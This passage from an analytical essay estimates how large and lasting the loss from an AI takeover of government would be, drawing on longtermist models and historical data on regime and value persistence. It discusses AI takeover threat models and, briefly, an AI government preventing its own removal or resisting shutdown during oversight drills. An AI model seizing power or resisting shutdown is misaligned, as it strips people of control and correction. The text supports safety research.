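Suppose a company's AI takes over a government, and AI rule then lasts 10,000 years and makes each year worth 0.4 units less than it would have been under human rule. If AI rule would never have happened otherwise, the takeover's contingency is 1 and it causes a loss of 4,000 units. If a rival's AI would have taken over 500 years later, with the same results and the same end date, the company's takeover added only 500 years of AI rule, so its contingency is 0.05 and it causes a loss of 200 units. Developers who say that somebody else will build a dangerous system if they don't are claiming that their contingency is low. If they are right, the loss that one developer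 causes is smaller, but the total loss from AI rule is still about 4,000 units.

The framework works best when an event mainly changes how long something lasts, but a transfer of power would change many things at once, including the risk of war, people's welfare and their freedom. MacAskill and colleagues would estimate each effect separately and add them up, though they acknowledge that it may be hard to find features whose values can simply be added. If the value of a future is closer to a product of its features than a sum, as Forethought suspects, adding the effects could give a badly wrong estimate.

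When the severity and duration of a loss are uncertain, another mistake is to multiply their averages to get the expected loss. Suppose an AI government is equally likely to be harsh and brief, causing a loss of 1 unit a year for 10 years, or mild and lasting, causing a loss of 0.1 units a year for 1,000 years. The total loss would be 10 units in the first case and 100 in the second, so the expected loss is 55. But multiplying the average yearly loss, 0.55, by the average duration, 505 years, gives about 278. This is too high because the harsher government is also the briefer one. MacAskill and colleagues warn against multiplying averages in this way. They instead define significance under uncertainty as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration, which here is 55/505, or about 0.11 units a year.

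### How unlikely regimes dominate the average

Persistence is usually the most uncertain of the three factors. It depends on the yearly reversal chance, which is the probability that a regime still in place at the start of a year ends during that year. If this chance stays constant at r, the regime's expected duration is 1/r years. A chance of 1% gives an expected duration of 100 years, and a chance of one in a million gives a million years.

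Now suppose that someone is 99% confident that AI rule would have a yearly reversal chance of 1%, but gives a 1% probability to one in a million. The expected duration is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,100 years.

About 99% of this total comes from the possibility given a 1% probability. It is still more likely than not that the regime would end within about 70 years. Both figures are correct, but only the average matters to someone maximising expected value.

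Averaging the reversal chances instead of the durations is an easy mistake in this calculation. The average reversal chance is about 0.99% a year, which seems to imply a duration of only 101 years, a hundredth of the right answer. A single best estimate of how often regimes fall can therefore leave out nearly all of the expected loss.

The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the probability of the durable regime were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected duration would fall to about 1,100 years. Few people could explain why they chose one of these probabilities over the other. More evidence that ordinary regimes fall within a century or so would hardly help, because the person in the example already believes that AI rule would probably be just as fragile. It would help more to know whether AI could remove the usual causes of collapse, and whether other causes would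 replace them.

The probability that the regime is the durable kind would rise slowly with each year that passed without a reversal. It would rise from 1% to 1.2% after 20 years and to 2.7% after a century, and would reach 50% after about 460 years. It would exceed 99% after a thousand years, but by then it would be too late to use that knowledge to prevent the transfer.

Past cases have the same limitation. By a standard statistical rule, if a type of regime has gone n years without a reversal, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly chance of reversal is below about 3/n. Showing that this chance is below one in a million would take three million years of combined experience without a reversal, equivalent to 600 such regimes all lasting through the 5,000 years of recorded history. A claim that AI rule would last for millions of years therefore has to rest mostly on reasoning about causes,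 as it does in *AGI and Lock-in*.

The loss would also stop growing if civilisation died out. Suppose civilisation has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending each year, whoever governs it. The durable regime would then last about 9,900 years on average instead of a million, and the overall average would drop from about 10,100 years to about 200.

Some philosophers distrust any argument that depends on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, a pattern they call fanaticism. A 1% probability is hardly tiny, since people insure against less likely events. But the same arithmetic gives great weight to much stranger possibilities. A one-in-a-million probability that AI rule has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being reversed each year would add a million years to its expected duration, about a hundred times as much as everything else in the example. Better data on regimes would not settle whether to accept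 that result, because that is a question about rational choice.

### Tarsney's model of a fading difference

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, built a model to find out whether people can still do a worthwhile amount of good in the far future when the effects of what they do become less certain with time. Longtermism is the view that people's most important choices should depend mainly on effects in the far future. His example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. The alternative is research to prevent human extinction, and its value beyond the next thousand years is

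EV = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt,

with the integral running from t = 0, a thousand years from now, until the universe can no longer support life. Here n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by time t. Tarsney chose most of the values to make things hard for longtermism.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
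| vₑ | Value on Earth per year | 600,000 units |
| vₛ | Value per settled star per year | 30,000 units |
| s | Speed of settlement, which determines n(t) | A tenth of the speed of light |
| t_f | Date when the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | Yearly rate of events that cancel the effect | Left open |

Tarsney estimates p with a rough calculation. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chances of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour. He considers the resulting value of p almost certainly far too low.

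The last factor in the formula, e^(−rt), is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the effect of the spending. Tarsney calls events that would cancel it exogenous nullifying events. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve and take its place. After either event, it would no longer matter whether humanity had survived the first thousand years.

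Research to prevent extinction does more good than public health in this model if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If people never leave the solar system, r has to be below 0.000000012, because each year of survival on Earth contributes only p × vₑ, or 0.000000012 units, and the difference the research makes has to last about 83 million years to be worth one unit. With space settlement, small changes in r have large effects, because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. Reducing r from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 raises the value of the research from about 3 units to about 33,000.

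Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about r and the other values. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle space, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that r would then be one in a million or less, makes the research worth at least 47 units. As in the persistence example, a small probability of great stability accounts for most of the average. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if people simply maximise expected value. But he worries that on some reasonable views the result depends on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

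The model can also describe AI rule, if the difference at stake is whether people or AI systems govern. A transfer of power to AI would then stop making a difference once people regained power, or once they would have lost it anyway. The rates of these two events add together. If AI rule had a one-in-a-million chance of being reversed each year, it would last a million years on average. But if a society that avoided it now still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling under similar rule in each later year, avoiding it now would make a difference for only about a thousand years. A transfer would therefore cause a very long-lasting loss only if both AI rule and the human rule it replaced were durable.

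Tarsney expects nullifying events, which cancel the long-term effect of a choice, to be more common for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because people can undo such changes or could have made them later anyway. If the arguments for lock-in are right, AI could make some institutions an exception. His formula also assumes that nullifying events are independent of the original choice, which would be false of an AI government that worked to prevent its own removal.

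### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that many estimates of what is at stake in the far future are too high. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model due to Ord, in which every century of civilisation has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, whatever the level of risk. So people who believe that extinction is likely should expect less from the future, and they can't also assume that preventing one disaster would secure billions of years.

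Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high for a while and then falls the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, the future can be worth much more than if risk stays high. With a risk of 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human existence. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only about a tenth of a century.

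His argument complicates estimates of the loss from AI rule, because the loss depends on how dangerous human rule would have been. If each century under an AI government is worth half as much as a century under human rule, but the AI keeps the risk of extinction at 0.1% per century, the future under AI rule is worth about 500 centuries of human rule.

| Extinction risk under human rule | Expected value of human rule, in centuries | Loss from AI rule |
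|---|---|---|
| 20% per century for ever | 4 | −496 (a gain) |
| 20% for five centuries, then 0.1% | 330 | −170 (a gain) |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 641 | 141 |
| 0.1% per century throughout | 999 | 499 |

The AI government is equally good in every row, so whether it would be a disaster or a rescue depends on whether, and how soon, people could have made themselves safe without it. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or space settlements would soon reduce the risk enough. Space settlements would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of one entity. This possibility is central to assessing AI rule, but Thorstad sets it aside because it raises questions too large for one paper.

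One reply to Thorstad is that we are uncertain how long the danger will last. If someone thought there was a 90% chance that human rule would always carry a 20% risk and a 10% chance that the danger would pass after two centuries, they would value human rule at about 68 centuries, 17 times as much as in the first row. But they should be uncertain about the AI too. If they gave its government only a 10% chance of being as safe as the table assumes, and otherwise expected it to face the same 20% risk for ever, they would value AI rule at about 52 centuries. The transfer would again cause a loss, of about 16 centuries.

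Thorstad also urges caution about Tarsney's assumption that value grows with the cube of time. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually, and even a spacefaring civilisation might not want to expand in every direction for thousands of years. If expansion started late, it would add little to the value of reducing risk now. An AI government that kept people on Earth would likewise deprive them of much less if they would never have settled the stars anyway.

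High stability is hard to achieve over very long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* illustrates this part of Thorstad's case with a civilisation that has a 0.001% chance of dying out in every thousand years, and so only about a 0.005% chance of surviving for a billion years. An AI government with the same chance of falling would be just as unlikely to last a billion years. But it would last 100 million years on average, so most of what people stood to lose might be gone long before it fell.

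In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives more general reasons to doubt that far-future effects should decide most choices. One is "rapid diminution", meaning that the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. Historians and economists who look for lasting effects often fail to find them. For example, fifty years after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, there was no statistically significant difference in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Thorstad accepts that there may be exceptions, such as a lasting loss of trust in the African regions that suffered most from the slave trade, but considers them rare and disputed.

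Another reason is "washing out". If people know little about whether an act is more likely to improve the far future or make it worse, the two possibilities largely cancel in the expected value. Persson and Savulescu (2024) suggest in *On the prospects of longtermism* that the possibilities would not fully cancel, because harming is easier than benefiting, which makes accidental effects more likely to be bad. If they are right, ignorance about the side effects of a transfer would count slightly against it, but it would also count against any drastic step to prevent one.

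Thorstad allows that these objections do not apply to some choices. His example is NASA's $70 million search for asteroids, which found about 95% of those near the Earth that are more than a kilometre wide. Extinction would last, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and the only question about value is whether human survival is good. The effects of AI rule might also last, but nobody has a record of forecasting how AI governments behave, and it is much less obvious that the future would be better without AI rule. Thorstad puts the dangers of AI among the speculative risks that are hard to forecast. He adds that attempts to reduce them can backfire, and suggests that early donations to OpenAI by people worried about safety may have funded a company that will build dangerous systems.

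This last point concerns what people can do about a loss, not its size. A transfer of power could be enormously harmful even if no donation or law predictably affected whether it happened.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness is a problem related to washing out, but more radical. People are clueless if they have no good reason to think one act's long-run effects are better than another's. The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Even a trivial act can change when two people meet or conceive a child, and so change who is born in every later generation. Lenman imagines an ancient bandit who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, it seems that nobody ever knows which acts are right.

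In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argues that many everyday cases are less troubling than this. Someone who helps a stranger across the road might cause the birth of a future tyrant, but so might someone who walks past. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the unknown effects cancel and the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit. She calls this simple cluelessness. In cases of complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. For example, a malaria charity saves children's lives, but it may also affect population size, economic growth and what governments do for their citizens. These effects could be good or bad and could easily be larger than the immediate benefit.

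Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) considers people whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Under one rule for such cases, a choice is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every point in the range. Mogensen shows that this rule can permit choosing a charity that most people would consider clearly less effective, because its expected long-run effects are better at some point in the range.

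There are specific reasons to expect a transfer of power to AI to prevent wars and cure diseases, and others to expect it to preserve moral errors and end self-government. These reasons don't cancel out just because they point in opposite directions. Suppose the future is worth 50 without the transfer, 80 with it if the AI is benevolent, and 20 if it isn't. If the evidence supports any probability of benevolence from 30% to 70%, the expected value of the transfer could be anywhere from 38 to 62. Compared with no transfer, that ranges from a loss of 12 to a gain of 12, so the evidence isn't enough to determine whether the transfer would be better or worse in expectation.

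Better evidence can end this kind of cluelessness. If tests narrowed the range to 20–40%, the transfer would be worth at most 44, which is a loss on every estimate. There is also little doubt that an AI government whose goal was to fill the world with something worthless would be worse than almost any human government, however uncertain the details of history might be. Cluelessness is therefore a serious objection to confident verdicts about AI rule in general, but a weak one to verdicts about particular systems whose goals people have good reason to fear.

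People can also know that an effect is likely to be large without knowing whether it will be good or bad, which increases the option value of waiting.

### Judging a regime from inside it

The loss formula compares the future under AI rule with the future without it, and people will only see one of them. A drug trial can compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, but nobody can run the same century with and without AI rule. If an AI government ended a war in its tenth year, its supporters could credit it with saving millions of lives, and its critics could reply that people would have made peace anyway.

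People under AI rule could partly estimate what they had lost by looking at neighbouring societies that humans still ruled. Many East Germans could watch West German television, which gave them some idea of how they might have been living. If some countries accepted AI rule and others refused it, people could compare their health, wealth and freedom. The comparison would be imperfect, since the countries would have differed to begin with and would go on affecting one another. If an AI governed the whole world, there would be no human-ruled country left to compare. It would also become harder over time to imagine how life would have gone under human rule. After ten years people might make a fair guess at what they had missed, but after 300 years they would be guessing about inventions, movements and people that had never existed.

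Forecasts written before the transfer would help a little. If independent groups recorded what they expected under continued human rule, later observers could check whether the case for the transfer had depended on predictions that were too pessimistic. The check would work only for the first few decades, and only for predictions that the transfer did not affect.

A regime may also shape the values by which people judge it. Suppose people give welfare a weight of 70 and self-government a weight of 30. Human rule achieves 70% of the best possible welfare and 80% of the best possible self-government, so it scores 73. AI rule achieves 95% of the best possible welfare but no self-government, so it scores 66.5. People would judge the transfer to AI rule a loss. Now suppose two generations of AI schools and AI companions change the weights to 95 and 5. Human rule then scores 70.5, and AI rule scores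 about 90. People would now judge the transfer a large improvement, although AI rule performs no better than before.

A desired dystopia, in Ord's sense, could win high approval in this way. But values can also change for the better. People might learn from experience that they had overrated self-government, as many people once overrated the glory of war. Judging the outcome by the standards people held in the year of the transfer would preserve any errors in those standards.

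How the values changed may be better evidence than the change itself. It would be reassuring if people had heard the best arguments on both sides, critics could publish and organise, and groups with different schools and media had reached similar conclusions. High approval only where the regime controlled what people heard would be alarming. Finnveden and colleagues' tests for distinguishing learning from drift in an AI could also apply to people, for example by checking whether the change depended on the order in which they heard the arguments. The tests need someone independent enough to run them, and a regime that wanted to stay in power might not allow that.

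### A two-part test for permanent loss of agency

Observers could ask the narrower question of whether people have lost control for good, instead of putting a value on the whole future. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed that the answer is yes only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. Meaningful influence means that people can in practice shape the most important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates.

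The test distinguishes losing influence from losing the means to recover it, which a single measure of control would not do. A country that let AI run its hospitals during an epidemic and took them back afterwards would lose some influence but keep the means of restoring it. In another country, ministers might still make all the important decisions while the last officials who could run the tax system without AI retired. People there would still have influence, but they would be losing the means to recover it if they ever lost it. The second country could be in more danger, even though it might attract less attention.

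Sienicki and Sienicki represent present influence by a number between 0 and 1, and the chance of avoiding permanent loss by a separate probability. They acknowledge the limits of both. Nobody has calibrated the influence scale, so a score of 0.4 has no agreed meaning. The score also doesn't show whose influence it reflects, and it might be high because a few owners have great power while most people have none. A low probability of recovery is only a forecast and does not show that recovery has become impossible.

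People who had not regained control by 2150 might still regain it later, so time alone can't show that the loss is permanent either. To call it permanent, someone must explain why every realistic route back would stay closed, and people can disagree about what counts as realistic. In Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, a strict reader could say that people still had a means of restoration and therefore had not suffered a permanent loss. A yearly chance of reversal would describe such a case better than a yes or no, although it would be just as hard to estimate.

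The proposal also warns against counting only catastrophes, such as a war started by AI, because people could also lose control permanently through gradual change. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and one in five catastrophes ends in permanent loss of control. That gives a risk of 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent loss in the 90% of cases without a catastrophe, this adds 2.7 percentage points. A forecaster who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of the 4.7% total.

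Recovery rates can also be misleading. Suppose people would recover from eight of ten possible catastrophes, and a new safety measure prevents six of those eight and one of the other two. People would now recover from two of the remaining three, so the recovery rate has fallen from 80% to 67% even though the number of permanent losses has halved.

Some present indicators bear on each part of the test, although none could measure permanence directly. For influence, observers could record how often officials reject an AI recommendation, how often courts overturn one, and whether policy changes when public opinion does. Sahoo predicts a decline in such challenges, but they might also decline because the AI was making fewer mistakes. A better measure would be the share of errors officials catch when some are deliberately inserted into recommendations. If they caught 80% one year and 30% five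 years later, their approval would have become a much weaker safeguard, even if the AI had improved.

Governments could hold drills to test whether people still have the means to restore human rule. A ministry might switch off its AI systems for a week and see whether its staff could still pay pensions and answer emergencies. Observers could also count the people trained to do the work, measure how long changing suppliers would take, and check who has the legal authority and physical access needed to shut a system down. They would especially need to know whether enough police and soldiers could act without AI, since a government can't enforce an order to dismiss its AI systems if those systems control all its forces.

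These measures would be most reliable early on, while AI systems still cooperated and people could still act on the results. A successful drill shows that staff can manage when an AI allows them to switch it off, but not what would happen if the AI resisted, which it might do only when something important was at stake. The result also can't be converted into a yearly chance of reversal, because a country might pass every test for 20 years and then lose the ability to recover in a single crisis. Repeated failures would be more informative, because a ministry that couldn't do without its AI for a week in calm conditions would be unlikely to manage during a struggle for power.

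## What history shows about how long regimes and values last

Nobody has observed a government by AI, so nobody can measure how often such governments end. Researchers can use the long record of human governments to estimate the chance that one ends in a given year, but the estimate depends heavily on what they count as an end. For example, a country can adopt a new constitution while keeping its rulers, or remain the same state after its rulers are replaced.

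### Constitutions

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. They counted a constitution as ended when a country suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's own amendment rules. They used event-history analysis, in which a constitution that is 40 years old and still in force counts as having lasted at least 40 years.

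Half of the constitutions had ended by age 18, and only 19% were left at age 50. (The later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years.) If the yearly chance of ending, r, is constant over the first 50 years, then

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.19, so r = 1 − 0.19^(1/50) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3% a year. In fact the chance falls somewhat with age. The same calculation gives 3.8% a year up to age 18 and 3.0% from 18 to 50. Within that overall decline, the 2007 paper found peaks at around ages 10 and 35. The book's estimates, which Elkins describes in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), have a single peak at 15 followed by a steady fall. Too few constitutions get past 50 to show what happens later, but old age does not make them safe. Sweden replaced one in 1974 after 165 years.

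A falling average risk does not prove that constitutions grow stronger with age, because the weak ones may end first. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 6% chance of ending each year and half have a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 3.5%. After 50 years, about 93% of the survivors are from the 1% group, and the average risk is about 1.3%, even though no constitution has become safer.

Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution with a fairly easy amendment procedure has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one with a fairly difficult procedure. A constitution may last because people can change what it says, so a long life is poor evidence of lock-in. The American constitution allowed slavery when it took effect in 1789, but an amendment has prohibited it since 1865.

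Parts of a constitution can outlast it. Across 92 features, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match. A constitution can also survive a change of regime. Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution, and Chile kept General Pinochet's constitution, heavily amended, after it returned to democracy.

### Autocracies

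In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz present data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine the group that leaders come from and who influences policy. In Iran, for example, the last shah and his father belonged to one regime. The clerics who took power in 1979 began another, which outlived its first supreme leader.

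Monarchies had about a 2% chance of falling in any given year, and military regimes about 13%. These rates combine regimes of all ages, so they do not show whether an autocracy becomes more or less likely to fall as it ages.

On average, a dictator lasted about seven years before being ousted, half as long as the average regime, and about half of dictatorships survived the dictator's fall. Parties, armies and royal families had therefore partly solved the problem of succession without immortal leaders, but this extended their rule by years or decades rather than millennia.

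More than half of the autocracies that fell gave way to another autocracy. Geddes and colleagues calculate that researchers who count only transitions to democracy overestimate the survival of autocratic regimes by 100%. Similarly, if AI governments each had a 2% chance of falling per year, but half of those that fell gave way to another AI government, people would have only a 1% chance of regaining power per year. The failure rates of human regimes may therefore make AI rule look easier to reverse than it would be.

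### Premodern states

States last longer than the regimes that govern them. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, used survival analysis to study 324 premodern states from a period of five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. In humans the risk of death doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few of them lasted for thousands of years.

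The cause of the early rise is unknown. The immediate causes of collapse, such as conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts, are easy to identify, but Scheffer and his colleagues think that something also weakens a state's ability to survive them. If so, a ruler who prevented coups and invasions might still become steadily more vulnerable to other shocks. This gives some support to Hanson's suspicion that a world government would decay from within, but does not show that the same process would affect AI.

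*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* gives a median lifespan of around 200 years for premodern societies, equivalent to an average risk of ending of about 0.35% a year. The table compares this rate with the others on the assumption that each stays constant, which is only roughly true.

| What ends | Yearly chance of ending | Half end within | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
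|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes, 1946–2010 | 13% | 5 years | Practically none |
| Constitutions, 1789–2006 | 3.3% | 21 years | 1 in 270 trillion |
| Monarchies, 1946–2010 | 2% | 34 years | 1 in 600 million |
| Premodern societies | 0.35% | 200 years | 1 in 32 |

Premodern societies look about ten times as durable as constitutions, partly because a society can survive many changes of government. Even so, with 0.35% of societies ending each year, only about one in a billion would last 6,000 years.

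### Values that outlast governments

Values can survive the fall of the people who imposed them, so the lifespans of regimes may understate how long a loss would last. Economists have tried to measure this persistence by comparing what people in a place did centuries ago with what their descendants, or the people who now live there, do today.

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, so in societies that farmed with ploughs, men did more of the field work and women more of the work at home. They found that countries whose people descend from plough users have fewer women in paid work today. To check whether the plough was the cause, they used differences in which crops the soil suited. They also compared children of immigrants living in the same country whose ancestors had farmed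 differently.

During the Black Death, many people blamed Jews for the plague. *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, found that German towns that attacked their Jewish communities in 1348–50 were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s than towns that did not. The paper used five measures of antisemitism: attacks on Jews before 1933, votes for the Nazi party in 1928, deportations, letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and attacks on synagogues in 1938. If this is right, local hatred lasted for almost 600 years, through many changes of government.

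*Persistence* (2023), a critical review on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, re-analysed seven studies of this type. It rates the evidence for lasting correlation as weak in the plough study and moderate in the antisemitism study. The plough result would not be statistically significant if the researchers had tested just two outcomes and reported the better one. In the antisemitism study, only one of the measures remained significant after a correction for testing several measures.

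### Kelly's critique and the replies

The economist Morgan Kelly raised a more general objection in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred neighbouring towns may provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Two things that vary gradually across a map can also appear connected by chance. When Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied basic checks for such geographical trends to 25 studies, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

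Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated separately but so that nearby towns had similar values. The two had no real connection, so a standard test should have found a significant one in about 5% of the simulations. It found one in 38%.

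Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, objected that Kelly's original paper had tested only one of the five measures of antisemitism, the Nazi vote in 1928, and had used the simplest calculation in each study. Most of the studies went on to control for region and other geographical differences, which removes much of the problem. When Voth applied Kelly's own method to the attacks on synagogues, random geographical noise predicted them better than the medieval pogroms did only 2% of the time.

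Conley and Kelly partly answered this objection by taking a calculation from each of 30 studies that included the full set of controls. After their own correction for geography, only two of the 30 results were still significant at the usual 5% level. For the plough, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance rose from less than 0.1% to between 18% and 28%, depending on the method. For antisemitism, it rose from about 1% to 7%, just above the threshold. Conley and Kelly still tested only one calculation per study. They stress that they have not disproved any of the findings, and write that an effect may exist but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

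In a separate dispute over the historical sources, Joseph Francis used large language models to reclassify the records behind the antisemitism study, and argued that its results depended on doubtful choices. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* that his reclassification changes about 8% of the classifications, contains many linguistic and historical mistakes, and overturns none of their conclusions. Their preferred method compares nearby towns with and without medieval pogroms, which also partly addresses Kelly's concern.

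The antisemitism finding has held up better than the plough finding, but even a secure finding of this kind would fall far short of lock-in. The review *Persistence* averages results from studies that tried to establish causes. It suggests that a place one standard deviation (a measure of how widely places differ) above average on a historical measure would be only about 0.11 standard deviations above average on the modern one. By that estimate, the past has some influence, but nearly all the variation between places has other causes. It is not yet known whether such effects usually fade, stay constant or grow over time.

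Values that seem to have persisted may also have been dormant. Voth describes Austrian towns that Ottoman armies attacked in 1529 and 1683. For most of the 20th century these towns were no more right-wing than others, but they became so after 2005, when a far-right party campaigned against Turkish membership of the European Union. The memory of the attacks had survived in street names and coats of arms, but it affected votes only when politicians used it.

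East Germany is a closer parallel to a regime that reshapes its subjects' values. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that people who had lived under communism favoured government support more than West Germans did, and that this difference would take one or two generations to disappear. Even that may overstate the regime's influence, because eastern Germany already had more communist voters and more working women before 1945. But the convergence followed the regime's fall and reunification, so it doesn't show whether values would recover under a regime that stayed in power.

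### Whether abolition had to happen

In 1700 slavery was legal in most of the world, and hardly anyone in power wanted to end it everywhere. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. If abolition was bound to happen, societies may tend to correct even their worst moral errors given time, but if it was not, a society that fixed its values too early could have kept slavery permanently.

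MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery might well not have happened. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the British campaign to unusual circumstances. A small religious group, the Quakers, had turned against slaveholding, and the American Revolution had made many Britons anxious about the moral standing of their empire. Despite their wealth and commerce, the Dutch had little organised opposition to slavery and kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Abolition could also be undone. Napoleon restored colonial slavery in 1802, eight years after revolutionary France had abolished it.

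*Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by the historian Eric Williams, gives the best-known economic explanation of abolition. He argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were in decline and its new industries no longer needed them. A broader version of the argument is that modern economies need skilled and mobile workers who have a reason to work well, so slavery would have died out eventually.

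Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) did much to undermine the narrower claim by showing that the slave colonies were still valuable when Parliament banned the trade. Britain later paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending, which would have made little sense if slavery had already been worthless. The broader claim is harder to refute, but an industrial economy can evidently use forced labour. Enslaved Americans worked in ironworks as well as in cotton fields, and both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labour in industry on an enormous scale.

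The countries that abolished slavery did not decide independently. Britain put pressure on others through treaties and naval patrols, and campaigners copied one another's methods. As with Kelly's point about neighbouring towns, dozens of abolitions may amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence that abolition was inevitable.

The timing of abolition was therefore probably contingent, but it is much less certain that slavery could have lasted indefinitely. In the framework MacAskill developed with Thomas and Vallinder, the abolition campaign's contingency was high if slavery would otherwise have lasted for thousands of years, and low if something else would have ended it a century later.

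If campaigning ended slavery, it relied on people who could publish, petition and vote, and on enslaved people who could revolt, as they did in Haiti in 1791. If economic change ended it, that was because employers needed willing human workers. A permanent AI government that could suppress dissent and did not need human labour would face neither pressure, so neither explanation is a reason to expect it to reform.

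### How far the record applies to AI

Every ruler in these records was mortal, had to arrange a succession, and relied on other people to grow food, collect taxes and fight. AI might remove all three limits, as Finnveden and colleagues argue. No historical comparison can show how long a government without those limits would last.

The surviving record is also selective. Small and short-lived states are less likely to have left writing or ruins, so premodern states may have been more fragile on average than the known ones were. Research on values is probably selective too, because economists rarely publish a study showing that an old attitude has disappeared. Voth sees good reasons to expect a link between early modern witch-hunts and attitudes to women today, but notes that no published paper demonstrates one. He thinks this may mean the link cannot be proven.

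Some people infer from the record that permanent rule of any kind is improbable. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2016. Some of these still exist, but if they too will end, and the regimes covered are a fair sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of regimes are permanent. Better technology has not obviously made political orders last longer, either. The telegraph, radio and computers all gave governments new means of control, yet Elkins and colleagues found that the average lifespan of a constitution fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since. Scheffer said in a University of Exeter press release that modern societies should not expect to be immune to the processes that brought down earlier ones.

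Others conclude that the 0.15% figure is an estimate for human regimes and cannot be used to estimate how long AI rule would last. The sample contains no regime with the features in dispute, and adding another 2,000 human governments would not help, because they would all have the same weaknesses. Earlier technologies increased rulers' power but still needed people to operate them, and those people could refuse.

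The second group is right that past failure rates cannot be applied to AI rule, but the rates do show how much AI would have to change. To lower a regime's yearly chance of ending from 3.3% to one in a million, AI would have to cut the risk by a factor of about 33,000. Loyal AI soldiers might prevent coups, which are among the most common ways regimes end. But they would not prevent the other leading cause in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which is change guided by the rulers themselves. Even if AI removed 99% of the risk, leaving 0.033% a year, a regime would be expected to last about 3,000 years.

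## Experiments on AI influence over values and collective decisions

No past society got any of its values from machines that had learned them from that society. Many people now talk to chatbots every week, so researchers can test some of the steps by which AI might change what people believe and how they make decisions together.

### A loop between models and users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a feedback loop between people and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could lock a whole population into false beliefs. The models learn people's beliefs from their writing and repeat them to users. Users then become more confident in these beliefs because they treat the chatbot's agreement as independent support, although it partly reflects their own opinions. Developers train new models on what these users write next.

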